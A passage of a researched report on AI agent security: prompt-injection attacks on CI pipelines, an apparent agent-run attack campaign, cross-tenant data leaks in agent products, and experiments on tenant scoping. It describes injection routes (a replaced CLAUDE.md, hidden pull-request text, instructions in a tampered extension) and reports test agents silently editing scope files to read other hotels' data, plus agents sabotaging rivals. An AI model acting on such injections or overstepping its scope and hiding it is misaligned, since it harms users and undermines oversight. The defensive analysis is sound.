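Ten days after the unauthorised Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking pipelines in earnest. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* says the campaign lasted about 37 hours on 27 and 28 February 2026, though Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, a StepSecurity report, dates it from 21 February to 2 March. These were real attacks, and the projects' owners had not consented to them. In this case the attacker was apparently also an agent. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent" and, according to Pillar Security, claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5. BoostSecurity says it used OpenClaw. The account's description of itself is weak evidence, and Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, more cautiously calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

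| Target | Weakness | Result, on Sharma's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, a security scanner | The job ran code from an outsider's pull request with the project's secrets | Code ran, and the attacker stole a personal access token |
| awesome-go, a list of software | The same | Code ran, and the attacker stole a token that could change the repository |
| Akri, a cloud project | Anyone could start a job that ran a script from their pull request | Code ran |
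| A Microsoft project | The job inserted a branch name into a shell command | Code probably ran |
| A DataDog scanner | The job inserted file names into a shell command | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a programming tool | The job inserted a branch name into a shell command | The injection fired, but the main payload failed |
| Ambient Code's platform | The job loaded an agent's instruction file from an outsider's pull request | The agent refused |

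Reports of how many attacks succeeded vary, and Sharma alone gives three figures: at least four, five, and at least six out of seven. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. The logs confirm that hostile code ran in three repositories, which is also Cohen's total. The count rises to five with the Microsoft and DataDog projects, where the main evidence is that a normally quick step took more than two minutes, and to six if RustPython's partial execution counts.

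Trivy suffered the worst damage. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, disclosed that the intruder used the stolen token to make the repository private, put an empty one in its place and delete years of releases. The intruder also published a tampered version of Trivy's editor extension, which was available for about 34 hours. Robert describes how it carried instructions telling AI agents on developers' own machines to write a report and upload it with the developer's GitHub access. Nobody has found a public repository of the kind these instructions were meant to create, so there is no sign that they worked. Still, the intruder was trying to get from one project's pipeline to the machines of everyone who installed the extension, using the agents already on those machines.

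Aqua removed the faulty workflow, revoked the token used to publish the extension and restored the repository. DataDog's maintainers deployed fixes within nine hours that limited who could start the job, cut its permissions and stopped it from inserting file names into commands.

Only the attack on Ambient Code tried to manipulate an agent in the victim's pipeline. The attacker's pull request replaced CLAUDE.md, the file Claude Code reads for project instructions, with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The agent's workflow had permission to change code, and any GitHub user could start it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the instructions as an attack, refused them and warned the maintainers. The attacker tried again with text that looked more like ordinary project policy, and Claude refused that too. The project later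 disabled the workflow.

Sharma's report describes a list of permitted commands that let the agent only read pull requests and write comments. If the model had been fooled, this list would have blocked the change to the front page, although Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held. The list would not have blocked the false approval, because the agent needed to write comments to do its job. A colleague who trusted that approval might then have merged the attacker's change.

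Sonnet 4.6's two refusals, compared with Opus 4.5's compliance in Khan's tests, also don't show that newer models have solved the problem, because the texts were different. Khan's text posed as a routine technical error and asked for one plausible step before the agent continued its work, while the Ambient Code attacker asked for obvious vandalism.

### The vendors' own configurations

Ambient Code's setup departed from Anthropic's guidance. According to Sharma, none of Anthropic's examples opens the action to every GitHub user, and Anthropic calls that setting "a significant security risk" in its security documentation. This might suggest that the problem comes from customers not reading the documentation.

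Researchers from the security company Novee tested that idea on the companies that make the agents and presented their findings at the Black Hat security conference in August. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that they found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the vendors' own repositories and with default configurations. A single untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise an automated workflow, which could lead to stolen credentials, an outsider's code running in the pipeline and tampered releases. Arent reports that Elad Meged, who gave the talk, chose these vendors because nobody could say they did not understand how agents work.

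Novee demonstrated these flaws but did not show that criminals had used them. Its work does make it hard to blame only careless customers. If the vendors' engineers left a path from a public issue to a credential, other companies that copy their setup will probably leave the same path.

Other researchers had found related faults in the same products. GMO Flatt Security examined how Anthropic's GitHub Action restricts who can start it. One mode checked with GitHub whether the account behind a request belonged to a human user. A second mode, meant for automated work, lacked this check at the time, so an outsider could get around the restriction and feed the agent untrusted text. Their example was the workflow Anthropic used to sort issues in Claude Code's repository. A project may therefore have limited who can start its agent, the first row of the table of links above, and still be exposed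 because the component does not enforce the limit.

Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the same action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content such as the body of an issue. Before the attack on Cline, Daelman of Aikido Security had described the general pattern, in which a workflow puts a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent with privileged tools. Aikido found this pattern in pipelines that used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's own AI service, and reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Google's repository for Gemini CLI was also affected, and Google patched it within four days of Aikido's report.

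Google's quick patch doesn't conflict with Novee's later findings, because a patch closes only one path through one workflow. Months later, the project may add another workflow that connects an agent to public text, and that workflow needs the same care.

### A reviewer with access to several projects

An agent can also let an outsider reach one project through another without running any of the outsider's code. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, tracking work and running pipelines. A company usually divides it into projects and gives each employee access to some of them. Microsoft provides an MCP server that connects an assistant to Azure DevOps. According to Microsoft's documentation, the assistant can then retrieve projects and teams, work items, pull requests, and the status of builds and pipelines.

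eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes a proof of concept by researchers at the company Manifold, in which an attacker with access to only one project uses a developer's AI assistant to reach another. The attacker opens a pull request in the first project and puts instructions in a part of the description that the website does not display. When a developer on that project asks the assistant to review the change, the MCP server passes it the full description, including the hidden text. The assistant then follows the instructions with the developer's permissions. In the demonstration, it reached a pipeline and a wiki in the other project.

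As with the read of Hill's bookings, an entitlement check would pass every request the assistant made. The attacker relied on the reviewer's own access to several projects and never obtained a key. The more projects a reviewer can open, the more an attacker in any of them can reach. Senior engineers tend to review the most code, so they are likely to be the most useful victims.

Microsoft's server had a guardrail against planted instructions, but it covered only some of the tools. An attacker needs only one uncovered tool that returns outside text. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report. A credential limited to the project under review, like the token that worked only for Harbour, would be a more dependable remedy.

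### Old weaknesses and a new entrance

Sceptics can fairly say that much of this is old pipeline insecurity under a new name. Khan writes that prompt injection, cache poisoning and credential theft are well documented, and Rizwan agrees that only the combination is new. The hackerbot-claw campaign is the sceptics' strongest evidence. It compromised, or nearly compromised, six of its seven targets through faults unrelated to language models, which a patient person could have exploited by hand.

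In the Cline case, the route to the publishing keys needed both the agent and the shared cache. If a simple script that labels issues by keyword had replaced the agent, the cache, the overpowered test keys and the long-lived npm token would all have remained, but a stranger who opened an issue could not have made the job run code. The stranger would have needed another way in, such as a faulty pull request workflow or a maintainer's stolen password. If the agent had stayed but the nightly job had not used the cache, the stranger could still have run code, but would have gotten only the Anthropic key and the ability to write on issues.

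Plain text could already become code in a pipeline without an agent. The branch name used to attack the Microsoft project probably ran because the workflow pasted it into a shell command. That kind of flaw can be fixed, as DataDog's engineers did in their workflow by passing file names as data, which the shell does not execute. Prompts have no equivalent fix, as the comparison with SQL injection showed. An agent's owner can therefore reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it while the agent reads strangers' text. Agents also bring this risk to jobs where nobody used to worry about an issue title.

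The Azure DevOps finding fits the sceptics' description least well, because nobody had misconfigured a pipeline, stored a key carelessly or run untrusted code. Reviewers have always had access to several projects, and this was mostly harmless because a person who reads a pull request does not follow instructions hidden in it. The weakness appeared when the company gave the same access to an agent that might follow them.

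For most pipelines, though, it is best to start by breaking the older links in the attack chain, because that works whatever the model does. Khan recommended that Cline remove its agent's shell access and keep caches out of its release jobs. Cline went further and removed the agent. If it brings one back, the release jobs will no longer load anything the agent's job left in the cache.

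## How do faults in shared services give an agent another customer's data?

In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the attacker relied on access that the reviewer already had. A fault in a shared service can expose records that the user was never entitled to see, even without an attacker. Adding an agent to a product creates several new places where such a fault can occur.

### How a shared service separates its customers

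In the hotel example, a filter in each database query keeps the tenants apart. A provider can also give each customer a separate database, but this becomes expensive once agents are involved. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that if every tenant has its own search index, models and tools, costs grow with the number of tenants, however little each one uses the product. With 200 hotels and three models, the provider would run 600 model copies instead of three.

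The filter protects the database, but an agent product also keeps copies of documents in a search index, answers in a cache and retrieved text in saved conversations. It adds a connector, which is a new way into the data, and often a service account under which the platform runs the agent. The database's filter does not cover any of these, so each needs its own check.

### The connector

A connector is a program, often an MCP server, that passes an agent's requests to the product. Asana, which makes project management software, asks users to log in and authorise the agent's application before it can reach their data. A typical connector then does the following:

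1. It saves a record of the session, including the user, the company and the token.
2. When a tool call arrives, it looks up the session that the call belongs to.
3. It requests the data from the product, either with the user's token or under its own service account.
4. It returns the result to the agent.

If the connector looks up the wrong session, it sends the request with someone else's authority, and the product treats the request as valid and returns that person's data to the wrong company. If the connector uses its own service account and doesn't specify the company, the product may not filter the results at all. Arceo and Narsing call this second fault tool-mediated disclosure, because the tool uses the agent's credentials when it should use the user's permissions.

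Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have exposed one customer's information to other users of the server, according to its notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). UpGuard believes the bug was there from the first release, which would mean it lasted about 34 days. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. The status updates copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) described the outage as "maintenance" until 16 June, when Asana named the bug and notified customers. The server returned the next day, and customers had to reconnect to it themselves.

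Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. This probably counts the companies whose data was at risk, since Asana notified every customer with a user of the server. The exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other items within the MCP user's permissions. This seems to mean that outsiders could have seen only what a company's own MCP users could see, because Asana offered each company a list of the users whose data others might have read.

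Asana told customers to check what they had retrieved and delete anything that was not theirs, so it had evidently not ruled out that some had received other companies' data. In a later quarterly filing, it said only that the flaw had "potentially" made some customers' data accessible to others. UpGuard wrote that there was no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data, but in the statement UpGuard quotes, Asana said only that no hack or malicious activity caused the problem.

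Asana attributed the June fault to a bug in its code and a flaw in how it implemented the feature, but did not say which step failed or how it found the bug. Adversa AI, a security vendor, blames cached results that the server returned without rechecking the tenant, but it gives no source and Asana has not confirmed this. In its report on a separate outage that November, Asana (2025) mentions that the MCP server relies on an outside storage service. This shows that a connector can depend on data stored outside the main database, but it does not explain the June fault.

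### The retrieval index

Many agents answer questions by searching a company's documents and adding the best matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The service splits each document into short passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the service also converts the question into a vector and retrieves the k passages with the closest vectors. Who owns a passage doesn't affect how close its vector is to the question's.

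Suppose one index holds all the hotels' documents, and Harbour's manager asks what the hotel charges when a wedding party cancels. The search ranks the passages as follows, and k is 3.

| Rank | Passage | Owner | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wedding cancellation fees | Lakeside | 0.93 |
| 2 | Wedding price list | Lakeside | 0.90 |
| 3 | Group cancellation fees | Castle | 0.88 |
| 4 | Event cancellation fees | Harbour | 0.85 |
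| 5 | Event deposits | Harbour | 0.81 |

Without a permission filter, three passages from competitors enter the model's context. The agent may also present Lakeside's fee to the manager as Harbour's, which would both leak Lakeside's data and give the manager a wrong answer.

A filter that checks only the finished answer acts too late, because the model has already received the competitors' passages and the agent may have used them in a tool call or saved them in the conversation. Arceo and Narsing therefore assume that a model may leak anything it receives, and require the check before the text reaches the model.

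A filter between the search and the model prevents the leak, but it removes all three results. The agent reports that it found nothing, although Harbour's own fees were in fourth place. The search needs to consider only passages that the manager may read, and then it returns the last two rows. Arceo and Narsing write the rule as follows, for a question q, a user u and a collection of documents D:

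{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here θ is the lowest relevance that counts as a match, and P is the access policy. An ordinary search engine applies only the relevance condition.

Filtering after the search works worse as the index grows. If the manager's hotels own one passage in 500 and every hotel's documents match equally well, the top five results will contain one of her passages in only about 1% of searches. Arceo and Narsing found that recall, the share of relevant passages that appear among the top five, fell from 1.000 in an index of 100 passages to 0.002 in one of 50,000. This failure is safe, but it makes the product nearly useless, which gives its developers a reason to weaken the filter.

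### What *Securing the Agent* proposes and tested

Arceo and Narsing, at the software company Red Hat, propose labelling every passage with its owner when it enters the index. The server then checks whether the user may search a collection and filters out passages that belong to anyone else, ideally during the search. Tenants can share one model because only permitted text reaches it. The server also runs the agent's whole loop of model outputs and tool calls. If the customer's own application ran the loop, a compromised copy could skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one.

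They tested this design in OGX, an open-source framework, with 300 invented documents, 100 for each of three tenants: finance, engineering and legal. They ran the loop on the customer's side and on the server, each with and without the filter. In each of the four arrangements, they ran 300 queries in which a user asked for another tenant's documents, such as a finance user asking for engineering material.

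| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions seeking another tenant's documents that returned at least one of its passages | 98% to 100% | 0% |
| Prompt injection attempts that retrieved another tenant's data, out of 90 | 72 with the loop on the customer's side, 56 on the server | 0 |

The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds to a request, though the researchers expect that streaming the answer would let users see the first words sooner.

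The test questions were meant to find another tenant's documents, so the 98% to 100% figure does not measure how often ordinary questions leak data. The zeros follow from the design if the login system matches each token to the right tenant, the ownership labels are correct and the database applies the filter. The test used a simple substitute for a real login system, and Asana's bug may have occurred because one of these conditions failed. The researchers also help develop the framework they tested.

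Without the filter, the injection attempts retrieved data through ordinary search, so the planted instructions were hardly needed. With the filter, the wording made no difference, because the filter uses the user's identity and not the text of the question. This protection requires the server to take the tenant from the token. Baig and colleagues tested what happens when the model supplies the tenant instead.

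A filter can also fail without exposing data to another customer. The Stack reported that in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat spent several weeks processing emails whose sensitivity labels should have kept it from using them. The bug broke companies' own rules about their data, but nobody reported that it let one company read another's email.

### Caches and saved conversations

A service that caches its answers builds a key from each request and looks for a result saved under that key. If it finds one, it returns that result without running the query or the tenant filter. Otherwise, it runs the query with the tenant filter and saves the result.

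If the cache key contains only the text of the question, one customer can receive another's answer. Lakeside's manager asks "How many rooms have we sold this weekend?", and the service saves the answer. Five minutes later Harbour's manager types the same question, and the service returns Lakeside's figure without querying the database. Such matches are likely because people rarely name their own company when they ask about it. The key therefore has to include the tenant, and the user's permissions if colleagues are allowed to see different records.

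A shared cache can leak information even when it never returns the wrong answer, because an unusually fast reply may indicate that someone else recently asked the same thing. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache attacks from their guarantee.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the application has to save the conversation and resend it with each new message. If the application looks up the conversation by an identifier without checking who owns it, a mistaken or reused identifier will put another customer's conversation in the model's context. The model will then answer from that text as though it belonged to the current user.

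Data can also reach the wrong customer when the application loads the right conversation. Suppose a consultant works for both Harbour and Lakeside, asks about Lakeside's prices, and then switches to Harbour without starting a new conversation. The Lakeside prices are still in the context when the agent drafts a report for Harbour. An entitlement check would pass because the consultant is allowed to see both customers' data, but Harbour is not allowed to see Lakeside's prices.

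Arceo and Narsing call this context accumulation. They recommend storing conversations separately for each tenant and checking authorisation at every turn. But checking the next request does not remove text already in the context, so the application would also have to record where each passage came from, or start a new conversation when the user switches customer. Their experiments measured search and speed, so they provide no evidence about how well this part of the design works.

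### Sage Copilot

Sage Copilot is an AI assistant in the accounting software of the British company Sage. In January 2025, a customer asked it for a list of recent invoices, and it "pulled data from other customer accounts including their own", an unnamed source told The Register. Landymore relays this account in *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*. After the customer reported the problem, Sage took the early-access assistant offline for several hours.

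Sage called the incident a "minor issue" in which the assistant had shown "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers. It denied that any invoices had been exposed and said it had fully implemented a fix. In both accounts, customers saw information they had not asked for, but the accounts differ on whether it included invoices. Sage did not say whose information it was. The assistant probably did expose other customers' data, but the evidence for this comes from one unnamed source, and Sage has published nothing that would let outsiders check its denial.

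A list of recent invoices has to come from live records, so training is an unlikely explanation for the incident, although Landymore connects it to the vast amounts of data used to train AI models and to how hard the models are to control. Some part of Sage's product must have retrieved the invoices, perhaps through an unfiltered query or a badly keyed cache, but Sage has not said which.

### The platform's own service account

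Companies can also run their agents on a cloud provider's platform. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, runs each agent in a project that Google manages, separate from the customer's own. The agent needs an identity to reach the customer's data, so by default Google supplies a service agent, which is a service account that Google creates and manages. If this account has broader permissions than the AI agent needs, any code that obtains the account's credential gets those permissions too.

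*Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, demonstrates this. It comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such risks. The researchers built a malicious agent and deployed it in their own account. One of the agent's tools requested the service agent's credential from the machine it was running on. The researchers then used that credential outside the agent and could read every storage bucket, or file store, in the customer's project.

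The same credential let them download software images that form the core of Google's agent service and that ordinary customer accounts could not open. It also let them read deployment files in the project that Google managed for their agent. One of these files named another restricted Google bucket, but the credential did not work there.

The token's scope covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow it. But Google also requires a separate permission for those services, which it does not grant by default, so the scope alone did not give access to them.

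Unit 42's researchers did not reach any other customer's data, although Unit 42 writes that it broke isolation. They crossed from an agent into the rest of one customer's project, and from that customer into Google's systems. Other customers would have been at risk if the credential had let someone alter the images their agents run on. Google told Unit 42 that controls prevent this. Unit 42 accepted the assurance and does not report testing it.

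After the report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to what the agent needs. XM Cyber, another security company, found two ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over powerful Vertex AI service agents, and says Google told it the services were "working as intended". Google's defence is fair in that customers can change the account, but they first have to know it exists, and XM Cyber calls these identities "invisible". A narrower default would also protect customers who never read the documentation.

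### What the model contributed

| Case | What is established | Did another customer's data leak? | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage Copilot | The company admitted that customers saw unrelated information | Likely, on one unnamed source's account | Unknown, since Sage has not published the cause |
| Asana | The company confirmed the fault | Possibly, though UpGuard reported no sign that anyone viewed it | Probably none in causing the fault |
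| Vertex AI | Researchers demonstrated excessive permissions | No | Very little, because ordinary code in a tool took the credential |
| *Securing the Agent* | Researchers measured leaks in a test system | Only invented data | None in deciding which passages the search returned |

Asana's server would probably have returned the same data to any program that sent the same requests, so a warning in the model's instructions would not have helped. In the Vertex AI demonstration, the tool requested the credential on every call to the agent, whatever the user asked.

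The model affects what happens after the leak more than the leak itself. On an ordinary web page, another company's name at the top of a record would alert the user, but an agent may combine that record with the user's own and return a summary that names neither company. After the Asana incident, Lee Neely advised administrators in SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) to review the access logs and to check AI-generated summaries and answers for other organisations' data. An agent may also act on the data before anyone reads it, for example by copying a competitor's prices into an email.

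Providers can look for many of these faults without using a model. They can create two test customers, give each a record containing a unique phrase, and send the same requests for both through the connector, the search index and saved conversations. They should run the requests twice, with a different customer going first each time, because a cache leaks data only to the customer who asks second. If either customer receives the other's phrase, a filter is missing somewhere. This test would not have found the Vertex AI problem, because finding it requires reviewing everything the service account can open.

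## Is it enough to check the tenant identifier when a model supplies it?

The filter in Arceo and Narsing's test worked because the server took the tenant from the user's login. In many other services, the caller names the tenant in each request, and the service checks that the user is allowed to see it. As the example of Hill's bookings showed, this check does little to keep an agent in the right tenant when the user has access to several.

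Baig and colleagues describe this problem in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a preprint from September 2026. Three of the four authors work at Fandaqah, the Saudi company that operates the hotel software they studied.

### What the check assumes

The usual check returns the rows of tenant t if t belongs to E(p), the set of tenants that principal p may access. Baig and colleagues point out that this relies on the rarely stated assumption that the caller's own program fixes the tenant's name. A booking page the manager has opened for Harbour always requests Harbour. An outsider could change that only by altering the program or stealing the manager's credential.

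When a model makes the request, the name depends on everything in its context, so whoever wrote a supplier's PDF or a note with a guest's booking can influence which hotel the agent names. The check passes as long as it is one of the manager's own hotels. One successful injection can therefore reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p),

where E(p) is the principal's entitlement, Rows(t) is all of tenant t's data, and ⋃ means that the sets are combined.

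Suppose the manager of Harbour and Hill has taken on a third hotel, Meadow. The database holds 4,000 reservations for Harbour, 9,000 for Hill and 7,000 for Meadow. She is working on Harbour, so her task needs at most 4,000 rows, but someone who controls what the model asks for can obtain all 20,000, though nothing from hotels she doesn't manage. For a manager with one hotel, the formula gives only that hotel's rows.

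The paper's title adapts Hardy's term, the confused deputy. A stochastic deputy has more authority than the current request needs and chooses which part to use. Its choice isn't guaranteed to be correct and may vary for the same input. It also receives instructions and data through the same channel, so Baig and colleagues think nobody can reliably correct how it chooses. Testing can't guarantee correct choices either, because a run of successful trials only puts an upper bound on how often the model is likely to fail.

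*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits its definition of a confused deputy to agents that reach something their user is not allowed to access, so the definition would not cover the manager's case.

Some agent software doesn't even make the conventional check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, they control which tools a model can call but don't check whether the user is allowed to use the values in a call, such as an account number. The developer has to add that check, unless the service behind the tool already makes it.

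### The experiment

Baig and colleagues gave an agent a hotel operations task in 373 trials. Only the tool server could log in to the database. The user was authorized to access three hotels and was working in one. A trial counted as a leak if the tool returned a row from either of the other two. The researchers judged this from the server's log because the agent's own account might be wrong.

They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model named a hotel as a tool parameter, and the server checked the name against all three hotels. The second added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asked. In the third, the tool had no hotel parameter, and the server read the hotel from a stored session.

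The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, GPT-5.4 mini and three tiers of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, and two small open models. Some agents reached the server through MCP and others through a command line.

In some trials, the user gave a plausible business pretext, saying they were preparing a comparison and wanted the same figures for another hotel. The table shows how many of these trials leaked data.

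| Model | Hotel parameter | Hotel parameter and written rule | No hotel parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 11 of 13 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 12 of 56 |

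With the parameter, agents tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials (63%). The server allowed all 26 attempts because the researchers had written it to serve any hotel in the entitlement, so the trials measured how often agents tried. That rate depends on the mix of models, since GPT-5.6 never tried and every other model always did. Several agents noticed the problem but carried on. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance, but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

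Whether these 26 reads were boundary crossings is debatable. The user asked for the figures and was entitled to them, so a real manager making that request would have authorised the read. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of agents that access more private data than a request needs, separates what the user's literal words require from what the user would want. Here both could include the other hotel's figures. The reads are a failure if the company meant to confine the session to one hotel, or if the person typing was not the manager. Baig and colleagues accept that a legitimate user might make this request, and argue that a model therefore can't be expected to tell honest requests from dishonest ones.

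The written rule worked well on Claude, which went from 18 leaks in 18 trials to none in 18. The 15 trials with GPT-5.6 add little evidence, since it hadn't leaked without the rule, and nobody tried the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini. Even combined, 0 leaks in 33 trials are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10%, which would mean as many as 100 leaks a month for a company whose agents received 1,000 such requests a month.

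### Hostile requests and differences between models

The researchers also tried two kinds of injection. One was text in the user's message disguised as a privileged system directive. The other was an instruction in a guest's note, which the tool returned with the booking. The table shows the leaks when the tool had a hotel parameter and there was no written rule.

| Model | False system directive | Instruction in a guest's note |
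|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The two small open models had only one trial of each kind, and one of those four trials leaked.

Claude refused every injection but complied with the business pretext every time, so a model that resists attacks can still read the wrong tenant's data when someone gives it a business reason. OpenAI's older model followed every false directive, while its newer ones followed none. A company's leak rate could therefore change sharply when it switches models or its supplier updates one, even if its own code stays the same.

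The guest's note is the best test of the main risk the paper raises, because a guest has no access to the system. It succeeded only with Gemini, in half of the trials. A further 108 injection trials, without the parameter or with the written rule, produced no leaks. But these trials used only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same injections without either defence, so they are weak evidence of how well the defences work.

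### Agents that rewrote their own scope

Without the hotel parameter, no call that named another hotel succeeded. But 12 of the 56 pretext trials still leaked because the test stored the session's scope in a plain file, and many agents could write files. Seven agents changed the hotel in the file they had been given, and five created a new file. None told the user. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar files and found only five of the 12 cases.

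Eleven of these agents ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers suspected that the difference came from having a shell, which lets an agent run commands and edit files. They tested Claude over MCP with and without one, and it leaked in 0 of 15 trials either way. An agent can rewrite its scope only if it can write to the file, but some models with that ability leave the file alone. Several Claude agents considered editing it and decided against it. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini ran only through the command line, so it is unknown whether they would have behaved the same way over MCP.

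Baig and colleagues conclude that removing the parameter is not enough by itself. The agent must also be unable to change whatever determines the scope.

Another reason not to credit the missing parameter with the whole effect is that the set of permitted hotels also changed, though the researchers describe the tool's parameters as the only variable. The server accepted any of three hotels when the tool had the parameter, but used only the session's hotel when it didn't. The researchers didn't test a server that kept the parameter and accepted only the hotel where the user was working, which would have refused all 26 reads.

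In ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, the model still supplies each value, and ordinary code compares it with a list that the operator wrote and the model cannot change. In tests with simulated payments, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacker that adapted to its refusals. This suggests that the essential step is to make the list narrow enough and prevent the model from changing it. Removing the tenant parameter achieves this with fewer checks for a developer to forget.

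### Taking the scope from a signed token

In the design that Baig and colleagues recommend, a request passes through these steps:

1. The identity provider lists the user's tenants in a token and signs it.
2. A gateway removes any other claim about identity from the request.
3. The server verifies the signature and takes the scope only from the token.
4. The database, or a layer just above it, adds the tenant filter to every query.

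If an agent edits the token, the signature becomes invalid, and the agent can't create a new one without the identity provider's private key. The researchers sent seven kinds of bad request to Fandaqah's live server, including a token with a widened scope and one without a signature, and the server rejected them all. The researchers did not test the whole path with a valid token.

The filter is safest in the database itself. PostgreSQL and SQL Server offer row-level security, in which an administrator attaches a rule to a table and the database applies it to every query on that table. The application first tells the database which tenants the session covers. Even if a developer writes a tool that requests all reservations, the database returns only those tenants' reservations.

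MySQL, which Fandaqah uses, lacks this feature, but a company can approximate it with views, which are saved queries that behave like tables. The application's account gets permission to read only views that contain the filter, and the database rejects any attempt to read the underlying tables. One weakness is that MySQL keeps the session's scope in a variable that the application can change.

A company that can't alter its database can send every query through a single module that adds the filter. Developers then can't forget the filter, but the database account can still read everything, so any code that bypasses the module can get every tenant's data. Fandaqah's live system uses this weaker arrangement. The researchers tried the version with views on a local copy only.

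Neither arrangement fully solves the manager's problem. If her token lists Harbour, Hill and Meadow, the filter allows rows from all three, and Reachable(p) is still 20,000 reservations. Under this design, nothing the model writes can extend the scope to a fourth hotel. Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool for selecting one of the user's tenants, with the server checking the selection. But if the model selects the tenant, planted text can still influence the selection.

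To get the protection that the experiment tested, the manager has to choose Harbour through a control that the model can't operate, such as a menu in the booking software. The server would then use a scope that contains only Harbour and that the agent can't rewrite.

### Joins that cross tenants

A filter on one table does not protect data that a query brings in from another. To show who is arriving, the software joins the reservations table to a customers table. A filter on reservations returns only Harbour's bookings, but it does not restrict which customer records are joined to them.

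In Fandaqah's database, those records can belong to another tenant. Hotels share a guest registry, so when a guest who has stayed at one hotel books another, the new booking may point to the record the first hotel created. Baig and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. On the link with the highest share of crossings, 15.72% of rows crossed. Every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

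The remedy is to filter every table in the query. Fandaqah's module does this automatically and refuses joins to tables that are not on an approved list. The researchers don't discuss what happens to the 15.72%, but Harbour would presumably lose access to the contact details of some of its own guests. A company might have to give each hotel its own copy of the record, which is a decision about data ownership that a filter can't make.

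### Slower queries

Databases use an index to find rows without reading a whole table. The ordinary ways of checking a row's tenant against a stored list apply a function to the tenant column, which prevents the database from using the index. With three tenants, one such query took 5,781 milliseconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it to turn the list into a small temporary table and look up each tenant in the index, and the new version took 101 milliseconds. The rewrite helps only where the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables they examined had none.

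The live system filters differently and slows down abruptly as a user gains access to more hotels. A query took about 1.1 seconds for 10 hotels but 10 seconds for 15, because the database changed its method of finding rows. The version with views, which gives stronger protection, took only 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. The researchers attribute most of the delay to a missing index, but they couldn't test this by adding one because their copy of the database was read-only.

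Opening a new database connection for each request added another 638 milliseconds, partly because the tests ran over a private network link. Fandaqah opens a new one each time because a reused connection might still carry the previous user's scope. The researchers now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the scope each time, although a faulty reset would give one user another's data without an error.

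These figures come from one company's database over three days, and outsiders can't easily check them because the researchers share only sanitised data on request. Another company should expect different delays, but it can look for missing indexes and unfiltered joins in its own system without running an agent.

### Should a company rely on the model's behaviour?

Behavioural defences, which try to keep the agent within its task, have better evidence behind them than the paper's argument might suggest. GPT-5.6 didn't leak in any trial, and one written rule stopped Claude from acting on the pretext. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) found a similar difference between model generations in simulated build pipelines, where two agents competed and each had permission to interfere with the other's work. Two newer Claude models never interfered in 100 runs, while older models did in about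 nine runs out of ten.

A developer can also make a crossing less likely without changing any permission, by changing how the software presents actions. Kanchi tested three of the older models, and none interfered when the software did not list the other agent's work as something to act on, even though the tool for doing so was always available. When the agents were competing and the software listed the action and stated its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs.

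Kanchi also argues that companies can't issue new permissions for every task, because assignments change hourly, so agents must keep to their assignments even when their permissions allow more. This is a reasonable objection to limiting every credential to a single task, but it is less convincing against limiting one to a single tenant. A manager switches hotels far less often than a pipeline switches jobs, and the booking software usually has to track which hotel she is viewing anyway.

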